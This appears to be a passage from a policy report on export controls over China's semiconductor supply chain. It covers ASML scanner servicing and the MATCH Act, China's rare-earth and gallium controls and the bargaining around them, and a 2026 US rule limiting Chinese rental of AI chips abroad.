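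Etching machines need new parts more often, but the parts are simpler. The plasma that carves the wafer also wears away the rings and liners around it, and fabs replace some of these within weeks. Deposition machines coat their own walls as well as the wafer, so they need frequent cleaning, along with new seals, valves and pumps. Chinese suppliers can copy many of these parts. Inspection machines, a market led by the American company KLA, only check the wafers, so a fab can run for a while with a faulty one, but it finds its mistakes late and wastes more wafers.

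There are few public estimates of how long fabs could maintain output, which depends heavily on how well they can improvise. Suppose each scanner needs a part that only ASML can supply once every two years on average. With no spares, about 61 per cent of the fleet would still work after a year and 37 per cent after two. But a scanner that fails because it lacks one part can supply the others. If there are five such parts and they fail equally often, parts from one failed scanner can repair up to four more, and about 90 per cent of the fleet would still work after a year. Stripping failed scanners helps little with laser chambers, because they all wear out at similar rates and a used one has little life left.

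### The three-year buffer

The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines to cover three years of expansion, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. This widely repeated figure, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers have three years' protection, appears to come from a September 2026 Financial Times article by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu.

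That stock of machines is for future production lines at two memory companies, not at SMIC, and it does not show how long existing lines would run without spare parts. A chipmaker could take parts from the new machines to repair old ones, but would then have fewer to expand with. It would also struggle to use the new machines as intended without the manufacturer's engineers, who normally install scanners and bring them up to specification. A ban on sales alone might therefore not slow CXMT until about 2029, while a ban that included installation and servicing could slow CXMT, and with it Huawei's supply of memory, almost immediately.

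### YMTC after October 2022

The closest thing to a test came when the first American controls took effect. They barred American companies and citizens from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. This covered memory chips with 128 or more layers, which YMTC made. Within days KLA and Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, stopped supporting the equipment they had installed at YMTC, stopped installing new equipment and withdrew their staff from its factory. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. In December the American government added YMTC to the Entity List, which also cut it off from most American parts.

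YMTC's expansion suffered first. The company delayed its second factory and reportedly cut about a tenth of its workforce, and some analysts expected it to leave the market for advanced memory by 2024. Existing production seems to have held up much better. YMTC's 232-layer chips were on sale in consumer drives in 2023, and by early 2025 it was selling a design with about 270 layers, close to its foreign competitors' designs. It has since been buying scanners to expand further.

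YMTC recovered partly because state investors put about $7 billion into it in early 2023, but its preparation probably mattered more. It began working to remove American technology in 2019, which gave it a three-year head start. Chinese toolmakers supplied replacements, and YMTC's own staff took over maintenance that visiting engineers used to do. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that YMTC, CXMT and SMIC have all replaced foreign etching, deposition, measurement and polishing machines with Chinese ones.

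A cut-off of lithography service would be much harder for Chinese chipmakers to withstand than the departure of American suppliers was for YMTC. YMTC's type of memory gains capacity by stacking more layers, which relies more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography, and its Dutch and Japanese suppliers did not leave when the American ones did. Nikkei Asia calls lithography the one remaining "daunting hurdle" for Chinese chipmakers.

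### Three countries' rules

The United States has the tightest restrictions. American companies need a licence to supply or service equipment at Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, and usually cannot get one. In October 2023 Washington exempted American citizens who work for companies based in allied countries, so ASML's American engineers could go back to work. Since December 2024 American rules have also covered some machines that foreign companies make with American technology, but they exempt the Netherlands and Japan. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Washington has not substantively updated its equipment controls since then.

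The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's immersion scanners, and extended the requirement to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, in September 2024. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Both countries also control some related software and technology, but unlike the United States, neither bars its citizens from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. ASML has expanded its service business in China. Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger* describes a new site in Beijing for maintaining and refurbishing machines.

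An American toolmaker therefore has to leave a fab that its Dutch and Japanese competitors can keep servicing. When it announced the bill that would change this, Senator Ricketts's office (2026) complained of a "competitive disadvantage" for American companies and a threat to the country's lead in AI.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) directed American diplomats to seek countrywide controls on certain equipment from allied governments, along with licence requirements, "with a licensing policy of denial", for exports to listed Chinese facilities and for servicing there. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill named five Chinese chip companies and included a ban on exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China. Lawmakers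 later dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which carve very deep holes at low temperatures. According to TrendForce (2026), the bill targets critical equipment that China cannot yet reliably make itself.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, according to TNW, Washington would impose its own by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which claims jurisdiction over foreign goods because of the American technology in them. The expanded rule would cover any equipment containing American technology, wherever it was built.

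A House committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by late July. Its supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). In early December the act was close to passing but was not yet law.

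Faisal also reports that negotiators softened the part on servicing. The earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new one would require them to get American permission. This could still amount to a ban if Washington refused every application. But permits can also carry conditions and expire, which would give Washington something closer to leverage than a ban would.

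If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the 150 days would run until late May 2027. Chinese fabs could spend those months buying parts, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect.

### Why the allies matter

The Dutch government opposes the bill. Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament asked Congress not to pass it in its current form. According to People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, the EU's trade commissioner voiced serious concerns, and the Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that his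 country must make its own decisions on export controls (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Requiring American permission instead of imposing a ban does not answer that objection, because Washington would still decide what a Dutch company may do in China.

The United States could do a good deal on its own to restrict servicing and spare parts. ASML's light sources come from its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, so American officials could block their export. ASML also does too much business in the United States to ignore American law. For a year or two, American threats might achieve nearly as much as an agreement with other governments.

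They would be a poor basis for a lasting ban. Gigaphoton of Japan also makes light sources for lithography, and Nikon makes immersion scanners, so a ban would need Japanese as well as Dutch cooperation. Dutch and Japanese officials would have to catch parts shipped through other countries, and they would try less hard to enforce a rule they resented. Toolmakers would have reason to design American components out of their machines, as Scharre predicted for chips. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers in allied countries gained revenue when Washington listed Chinese companies. If the allies agreed to the ban, however, a Chinese fab would have almost no other source of scanner parts.

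### Chinese scanners

China has started making its own immersion scanners. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identified Aishengna, a Shanghai company, as the leader of the effort. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, which chipmakers were checking for use in production. Reuters reported a plan to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng, another Shanghai company, would make 12 by the end of 2026.

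These may be partly the same machines, so adding the figures together could count some twice. Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, and The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* found that the two companies share an address. At 20 machines a year, China would need about 17 years to replace its 343 foreign scanners one for one. Production would presumably grow, but each Chinese machine does less work than an ASML one. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan told the Financial Times that they would take several years to approach ASML's productivity.

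SMIC has been testing the Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025. Tom's Hardware reports a comparison with a 2008 ASML model, while TNW cites a UBS analysis that puts Chinese lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004. SMIC has tried to reach 7 nm with the scanner using multiple exposures, but still relies on ASML machines for production.

The scanner is also only partly Chinese. According to the Financial Times, it uses projection lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders thought the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. That market may supply enough lenses for a few prototypes, but not for hundreds of scanners. Huawei is funding Chinese suppliers of optics and light sources to replace foreign parts. One Huawei-backed fund took a 37 per cent stake in a lens maker for about $15 million in 2023, less than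 a quarter of the price of one ASML scanner. Lin thought a light source was easy to build but hard to keep stable at high power.

Even with a Chinese scanner, fabs would still depend on foreign photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that records the pattern on the wafer. James (2026) reports in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the kind that immersion scanners use. Japan makes most of it. Photoresist usually spoils within a year, so fabs cannot stockpile it several years ahead as they can with machines.

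Chinese-made EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

| Milestone | Expected date | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng scanner joins production lines | From 2027 | Target relayed by Tom's Hardware |
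| China makes scanners like those it cannot buy | 2030 | Estimates that @lithos_graphein rejects as too early |
| First viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm chips | 2038 | James |
| EUV prototype makes working chips | 2028, or more likely 2030 | Official target and insiders' view, from Reuters |

The dates differ so much partly because a fab would not necessarily choose to run a machine all day just because it can print a 7 nm pattern. Premise 3 requires large numbers of machines that fabs would choose to run all day, with Chinese lenses, lasers and chemicals. On present evidence, China is unlikely to have these before the 2030s. The premise is already much closer to being true for etching, deposition and polishing machines.

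### Using the leverage or keeping it

Withdrawing service would damage China's production of AI chips more than most other measures Western governments could still take. But it would be hard to repeat, because once Chinese fabs had learned to run their scanners without outside help or had replaced them, Western governments would have little left to withdraw.

A cut-off would probably speed up replacement too. Chinese fabs avoid domestic scanners mainly because an immature machine ruins wafers while its makers learn to improve it. A fab has no reason to accept those losses unless its ASML machines are failing. Lin argued that restrictions could improve Chinese suppliers much faster than expected by pushing fabs to work with them. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that reached a similar conclusion about the controls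 so far.

@lithos_graphein goes further and argues that a service ban would give China the technology the ban is meant to withhold. Once ASML stopped servicing its machines, Aishengna could service the whole fleet and take the machines apart. It could also collect the machine data that ASML uses to improve each new model, which even the fabs cannot see. The engineer also says that Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still cannot get them into advanced fabs. If so, continuing to sell China some ASML scanners may be the best way to keep a Chinese rival out of the market.

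The argument about data is stronger than the one about taking machines apart. China has had these scanners for years, and the Shenzhen prototype suggests that ASML's service contracts have not prevented reverse engineering. Owning a machine also doesn't reveal how to make its hardest parts, as China found with airliner engines. But if China had to keep a fleet of 350 scanners running without ASML, its engineers would get a great deal of practice and a paying customer for every part they managed to copy.

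Allowing normal servicing to continue also has drawbacks. It supports CXMT's expected growth in high-bandwidth memory, most of which will depend on foreign scanners. Each year of normal service also gives fabs more time to stockpile parts and train their own technicians, and YMTC made good use of three such years.

Evidence on lenses, lasers and production numbers suggests that Chinese scanners will not soon make the controls irrelevant, contrary to Washington's case for acting quickly. If replacing the foreign machines takes until well into the 2030s, governments can wait several years without losing most of their leverage. The better argument for a cut-off now is that the next few years matter most for AI. Anyone who accepts this argument should be willing to lose the leverage for good, and doubts about it are a good reason to prefer permits to a ban.

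### Servicing in exchange for monitoring

Permits could also serve AI safety directly. American and Dutch officials could license service at a Chinese fab for six months at a time, on condition that the fab reported how many AI processors it made and who bought them. Visiting engineers know how many scanners a fab has and roughly how heavily it uses them. Their knowledge, combined with the scanners' records of wafers exposed, would set an upper limit on what the fab could have produced. If a fab reported 1,000 wafers of AI chips a month while its scanners had processed enough for 5,000, inspectors could ask it to explain the difference.

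This would monitor only the supply of chips. Other governments could use it to estimate how much compute China was adding each year, which would help them maintain an international register of chips like the one Sastry and colleagues discuss. To find out whether anyone was using those chips to train a dangerous model, they would need China to allow some form of monitoring in its data centres.

Beijing might well refuse even the limited version. It has already complained about alleged back doors in the H20, and Dutch engineers who actually reported on Chinese fabs would be even harder to accept. China would also have to trust the West to keep the conditions modest, as in the model by Clayton and colleagues. That trust would be hard to win after the West had spent 2026 debating a total ban on servicing. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also have to promise to keep the conditions modest.

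China would have much more to lose by refusing this offer than it did by refusing the H200. It could turn down the H200 and keep making its own chips, but without service for its machines it would gradually lose that ability. Beijing might therefore see the offer as a threat and put even more money into replacing ASML.

It is unclear whether anyone has formally proposed such a trade. Khan's proposed bargain over chip subsidies has the same structure but a commercial aim. Khan's reporting rules for exporters would cover only the chips China imports, whereas conditions on servicing would cover the chips China makes, as long as it makes them on foreign machines.

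## China's controls on rare earths, gallium and germanium

A ban on servicing ASML's machines would expose the countries that imposed it to retaliation, because China can withhold materials that Western chipmakers need. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and most of its gallium and germanium. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of all of these, more than once within days of a new American chip control. If Western governments cannot use their chip leverage without being harmed in return, that leverage is worth less than the V − A given by the earlier formula, and they give up less if denial causes them to lose it.

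### What the materials do

An AI processor is mostly silicon, so these metals matter more for the machines that make it and the equipment around it. Etching machines carve wafers with plasma, which also wears away the machine's own parts. Particles that flake off can ruin chips. Toolmakers reduce this contamination by coating the parts with compounds of yttrium, a rare earth, according to an article about yttrium prices from the Chinese news site Guancha (Wang, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*). Jet engines and gas turbines also need yttrium, in the coatings that protect their blades from heat.

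The strongest permanent magnets contain the rare earth neodymium, and manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. Fabs use these magnets in motors that position wafers and turn vacuum pumps, and data centres use them in hard drives and cooling fans. Gallium goes into lasers that send data between servers and into compact power converters. Germanium goes into the glass of optical fibres and the silicon of some fast transistors.

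Each use takes so little metal that a toolmaker can afford to pay a hundred times the usual price for yttrium, but it has a serious problem if nobody will sell it any.

### Why refining is the chokepoint

Companies mine almost no gallium directly. They recover it while refining bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and they get germanium mainly from zinc refining and coal ash. Many countries refine alumina, but few of their refineries recover the gallium.

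Several countries mine rare earths, but the ore contains many of them mixed together, and they are so alike chemically that separating them is slow. A refinery dissolves the ore and mixes the solution with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each round multiplies the ratio of the first element to the second by 1.5, a mixture of equal parts takes about 23 perfect rounds to reach a purity of 99.99 per cent. The refinery has to do this for each pair of neighbouring elements and recover what every round leaves behind, so a plant runs hundreds of tanks in sequence.

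The table's mining and gallium figures come from the US Geological Survey, and its refining figure comes from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The figure for heavy rare earths, the scarcer group that includes dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, comes from the consultancy CRU, as cited by Wang. The germanium figure is a common but rough estimate.

| Stage of production | China's share | Year |
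|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, mining | about 70% | 2024 |
| Rare earths, refining | over 90% | 2026 |
| Heavy rare earths, separation capacity | about 99% | 2026 |
| Gallium, first production from ore | about 99% | 2024 |
| Germanium, refining | about 60% | 2023 |

Even ore from Myanmar, an important source of heavy rare earths, has long gone to China for processing.

The yttrium market is also tiny. Ore mined worldwide in 2025 contained an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide. At the Chinese price of about $9 a kilogram, that would be worth $90 million to $140 million, less than the price of two ASML immersion scanners. Few companies would build a refinery for a share of that, particularly against an established competitor with lower costs.

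### From licences to foreign-made goods

In July 2023, a few days after the Dutch government published its licensing rules for ASML's scanners, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium. The requirement took effect in August.

On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China tightened its controls on exports to the United States. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), China would not in principle permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and would check graphite buyers more strictly. It also banned exports to American military users of any dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses.

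From 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China also required licences to export seven rare earths to any country. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the controls cover samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with their alloys, oxides and magnets.

On 9 October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths, some refining equipment and, for the first time, rare-earth goods made abroad. According to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export magnets if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The same applied to sputtering targets, the blocks of metal that some deposition machines use to coat wafers. The rules also covered listed goods that foreign companies made from Chinese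 rare earths with refining, magnet-making or recycling technology, and listed goods originally produced in China, according to CSET's translation of the notice.

China's October rules borrowed much from US export controls. The United States had long claimed jurisdiction over foreign chips made with its technology. Nine days before China's rules, it had also published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to any company at least 50 per cent owned by them. China's rules refused licences to companies on its own lists and, using the same 50 per cent threshold, to their subsidiaries (Mayer Brown, 2025).

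Under the controls, officials would also review exports case by case if they were intended for logic chips of 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the machines and materials to make either. The same applied to exports for AI with potential military uses. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called these criteria almost identical to the American ones, although the American memory limit that affected YMTC in 2022 was 128 layers.

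China's commerce ministry said that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users, according to China Daily. That may be true, but it does not explain why the ministry used thresholds from American chip controls. The ministry more likely wanted to show Washington that China could retaliate with similar controls.

### The truce and its expiry

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October rules for a year, before the parts on foreign-made goods had taken effect, and later also suspended its December 2024 ban. Fortune (2025) reported that China also agreed to end investigations of American chip companies. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year.

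China kept its April 2025 licensing requirements, its 2023 requirements for gallium and germanium, and its ban on supplying the American military. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) nonetheless described the deal as effectively eliminating China's current and proposed controls. It said China would issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, for American users and their suppliers. Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals?* noted that the Chinese account differed on this.

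When the one-year suspensions ran out in November 2026, both governments briefly extended them. China kept the October rules suspended until 10 January 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) set the same date for the American rule. China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States stays suspended until 27 January. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reported that China also extended its suspension of some tariffs, port fees and restrictions on 27 American organisations. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that a further extension would probably wait until the two presidents met in Miami in December.

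Neither government has repealed its suspended rules, so they will return automatically if the January dates pass without an agreement.

### Shortages

European yttrium oxide cost about $1,150 a kilogram in November 2026, around 125 times the Chinese price. Wu (2026), in *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*, put the price increase between the end of 2024 and September 2026 at 174-fold. Dysprosium cost about 20 times as much outside China as inside it, gallium 12 times and terbium eight times. The gallium gap suggests that suspending the ban on exports to the United States did not restore normal trade, probably because the older licence requirements still applied.

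Shortages forced some factories to pause production. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. In early 2026 two North American makers of coatings told Reuters that they had paused some production because they lacked yttrium. One of them reserved its remaining stock for engine manufacturers and other large customers. China shipped about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March, none in May or June, and some in July.

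A licence does not guarantee delivery. Wang reports that some Chinese suppliers with licences were reluctant to ship in case the goods reached a restricted user. Crosignani and colleagues found that American companies behaved similarly when they dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list.

Japan suffered more. Relations with China worsened after Japan's prime minister spoke about a possible emergency over Taiwan, and China tightened controls on exports to Japan in January 2026. Chinese shipments of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026. Japan's total imports of the oxide fell by about 70 per cent, to 294 tonnes, which implies that imports from other countries roughly tripled, from about 90 tonnes to 280.

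Japan bought more from South Korea and the United States, and also turned to Germany, Turkey and Estonia. Since China has nearly all the separation capacity, much of this material was probably Chinese, either from old stocks or re-exported. The chief executive of Aclara, a rare-earth company, thought that most yttrium on sale abroad had probably left China before the controls. The United States had already obtained antimony through third countries. Reuters reported that US imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after China's ban nearly matched the total for the previous three years.

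So far the damage to chipmaking seems limited. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said the yttrium shortage had not affected its production. Chipmakers are several steps removed from the refinery, and each company in between holds some stock, so a cut in exports takes time to reach them. The same delay means that a shortage could continue for months after China resumed exports.

The controls can also hurt Chinese chipmakers. Mitsui Kinzoku of Japan planned to buy yttrium in China, make it into coating material for chipmaking machines and sell the material to Chinese customers. In August its president said the company had no yttrium to spare for exports to China.

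### What Washington gave up

The clearest American concession was suspending the Affiliates Rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington was doing so "in return for" the suspension of China's October rules, Kharon reports. This affected chip policy because the rule would have stopped listed Chinese companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. It would have made evasion harder, though it would not have caught buyers who hid their ownership.

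There were earlier signs of the same pressure. In late May 2025, when Chinese rare-earth exports were still low, the United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June that the United States would lift such measures as the rare earths arrived, and it lifted the software ban in early July. Later that month, Lutnick said that resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China was part of the deal over magnets, though he also argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers using American technology.

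In each case Washington mostly withdrew something it had imposed a few weeks or months before. The software ban was a response to the shortage of rare earths, so lifting it left China no better off than in April. China had likewise suspended its rules on foreign-made goods before they took effect. On this evidence, China can stop or reverse new American controls by restricting mineral exports, but it has not got Washington to loosen the older ones.

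The H200 would be the exception, because Washington had never before allowed its sale to China. An analyst quoted by AsiaOne counted an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains. But the evidence linking the H200 decision to minerals is weaker than Lutnick's statement about the H20. Nvidia's lobbying and the US government's share of the revenue could explain the decision on their own.

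The threat also did not stop Washington from tightening controls in November 2026, when a new restriction on China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The truce was due to expire in under two months. China has vowed to retaliate against such measures, so the full consequences may not yet be visible.

Much of the pressure on Washington came through companies. One large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it lacked Chinese licences, and the White House raised its case with Beijing. In September 2026 Japanese representatives asked American companies to press Washington to negotiate for more supplies. Beijing, by contrast, made Chinese companies go without most of the H200s they wanted. A shortage may therefore influence Washington more than an equally costly one would influence Beijing.

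### China's own lost leverage

The objection to denying China chips also applies to China's mineral controls, because buyers who fear another cut-off look for other suppliers. After China held back rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, the Japanese trading company Sojitz began working with Lynas, an Australian miner with a refinery in Malaysia. In October 2025, Sojitz started importing dysprosium and terbium from that refinery.

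Reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths was slow partly because China resumed exports and prices collapsed. Molycorp, which owned the main American rare earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015. China could undercut new producers the same way, since a refinery that is viable when yttrium costs $1,150 a kilogram would fail at $9.

Western governments now try to prevent this with guaranteed prices. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) describes a ten-year American contract that guarantees the miner MP Materials $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium. A lender can then judge whether a project will repay its loan without guessing what China will do. Beijing's block on H200 imports similarly protects Huawei from foreign competition.

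However, the American guarantee does not address the worst shortages. It covers neodymium and praseodymium, which are among the few rare earths that China left off its lists, and does not directly help with yttrium. The same article cites an estimate from Sprott, an investment company that sells mining funds, that even a much smaller price gap could make Western refineries viable.

The trade formula used earlier suggests that new suppliers would quickly reduce China's leverage. If buyers can switch as easily as in the earlier example, losing their Chinese suppliers multiplies their costs by 3.2 when those suppliers have 99 per cent of the market, and by 1.8 when they have 90 per cent. Actual price gaps of 125 times show that yttrium users cannot switch nearly so easily at short notice. But the most important users need so little that a few modest refineries could supply them.

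China could slow this down by restricting raw materials while continuing to export finished parts. Wu reports an analysis in the Japanese business press that it may do so, and that Japanese carmakers were considering buying more Chinese motors and magnets. This strategy resembles CSET's plan to withhold chipmaking machines from China while selling it finished chips.

### A refinery or a lithography machine

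Replacing Chinese refineries should take less time than replacing ASML. Sojitz expects additional heavy rare earths from Malaysia, including yttrium, in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and Lynas plans to produce yttrium there by 2028. The Belgian company Solvay has signed a contract for yttrium-bearing material from Brazil, which it will process in France. Those shipments are due from 2028. In November 2026 USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado. If these plans hold, substantial supplies will arrive about three years after the April 2025 controls.

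China's first immersion scanners are only entering fabs now, and replacing the foreign scanners will probably take until well into the 2030s. Official and reported targets have slipped before. Harithas reported in a CSIS paper that Huawei aimed to make 5 nm chips with its own EUV machine by 2026 and reach volume production by 2027. By December 2025, insiders thought the Shenzhen prototype would more likely produce working chips in 2030. Mining projects also run late, so the Western dates are somewhat doubtful too.

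The difference is partly that Solvay already knows how to separate rare earths, while Chinese engineers still have to learn how to make some of a scanner's hardest parts. A refinery also has a fixed target, as India's rocket engineers did, because pure yttrium oxide does not improve from year to year. The main obstacle is money, but the sums are modest. Shin-Etsu Chemical plans to spend at least 35 billion yen, about the price of three ASML immersion scanners, on a Japanese plant that could refine 16 rare earths.

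Buyers can also stockpile the metals, which is much cheaper before a cut-off than after one. Yttrium oxide keeps for years, unlike the photoresist that Chinese fabs need. In 2025 Japan was importing about 1,300 tonnes of the oxide a year. That amount would cost about $12 million at the current Chinese price, but $1.5 billion at the European price of November 2026.

### Enforcing or bargaining over limits on compute

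Suppose Washington threatened to stop servicing Chinese fabs unless Beijing accepted limits on large training runs. Beijing would believe the threat only if Washington stood to gain more by carrying it out than it expected to lose through retaliation. With B as the gain, L as the cost of retaliation and q as its probability, this means

B > q × L.

If B is 20, L is 50 and q is 60 per cent, Washington's expected loss is 30, which is more than B, so it should back down. If stockpiles and new refineries reduce L to 20, the expected loss falls to 12, which is less than B, and Washington can go ahead. Spending on yttrium stockpiles and refineries would then help enforce a compute regime as much as a stricter rule on chips would.

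A lasting ban on servicing needs Japanese cooperation, and China has shown that it can cut supplies to Japan while its truce with Washington continues. Tokyo would have to weigh that risk in deciding whether to cooperate. American stockpiles would help Japan only if Washington was willing to share them.

Western governments have a reason to wait before using their leverage, because China's hold over heavy rare earths will probably weaken from about 2028, while the West's hold over lithography should last longer. Governments that expect dangerous AI systems before China's hold weakens would have to use their leverage while China's retaliation could still do the most harm.

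Mutual dependence could also help an agreement last. If each side can punish the other for breaking it, both have a reason to comply, and neither has to trust the other's goodwill. They could exchange concessions in small steps, such as a few months of servicing for a few months of mineral licences and reports on chip production. A former Chinese foreign ministry official told Reuters that China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step, which would suit such an arrangement.

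But the two governments already use these materials to bargain over almost everything else. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen talks covered AI safety along with tariffs, farm goods and oil shipments. If Washington uses its chip leverage to win soybean sales, or Beijing restricts yttrium over Taiwan, the penalties no longer depend on how either side uses its compute. A compute agreement would work better if both governments set aside particular supplies for it and promised not to withhold them over other disputes, though a truce renewed two months at a time is a weak basis for such a promise.

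## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad

Premise 4 is that later AI governance tools work only through inputs that Western governments can withhold. One such tool is cloud screening, in which companies that rent out AI chips check who their customers are and report or refuse some of them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres around the world to check whether their large customers are Chinese. The rule affects Chinese developers only as long as they want to rent chips made with American technology.

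### How Chinese companies used chips they could not import

A developer can train a model on rented chips that never enter its country. Engineers in Beijing can send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train on Nvidia chips there, and download the finished model. Many Chinese technology companies relied on such rentals for training, according to *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In October 2026 a rack-scale system of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China, so a data centre abroad could buy one for about a fifth of the price in China.

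Megaspeed, based in Singapore, was one of the companies renting out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China itself, which would be illegal. Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers was not illegal.

Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who logs in to a remote computer receives none of these. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, traces this position to an opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same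 chips from a Malaysian company without one.

The new rule also contains claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls these claims "significant but contestable". Data centres may therefore face disputes over contracts they signed before November.

### Earlier proposals

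In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025.

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same month, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some trained models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud providers to ask in some cases whether a customer intended to export the model it was training. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

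The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access. By mid-November 2026 it had passed the House but had not become law. BIS acted without the bill by controlling the chips instead of the rental. A company that ships chips to a data centre now needs a licence if it knows the centre will rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

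### What the rule requires

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to supply compute from data centres anywhere in the world to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Officials review applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban.

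A customer's nationality depends on the headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership. A Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou therefore counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access. A reseller that trains models for a Chinese company gets no exemption, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. Sellers and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

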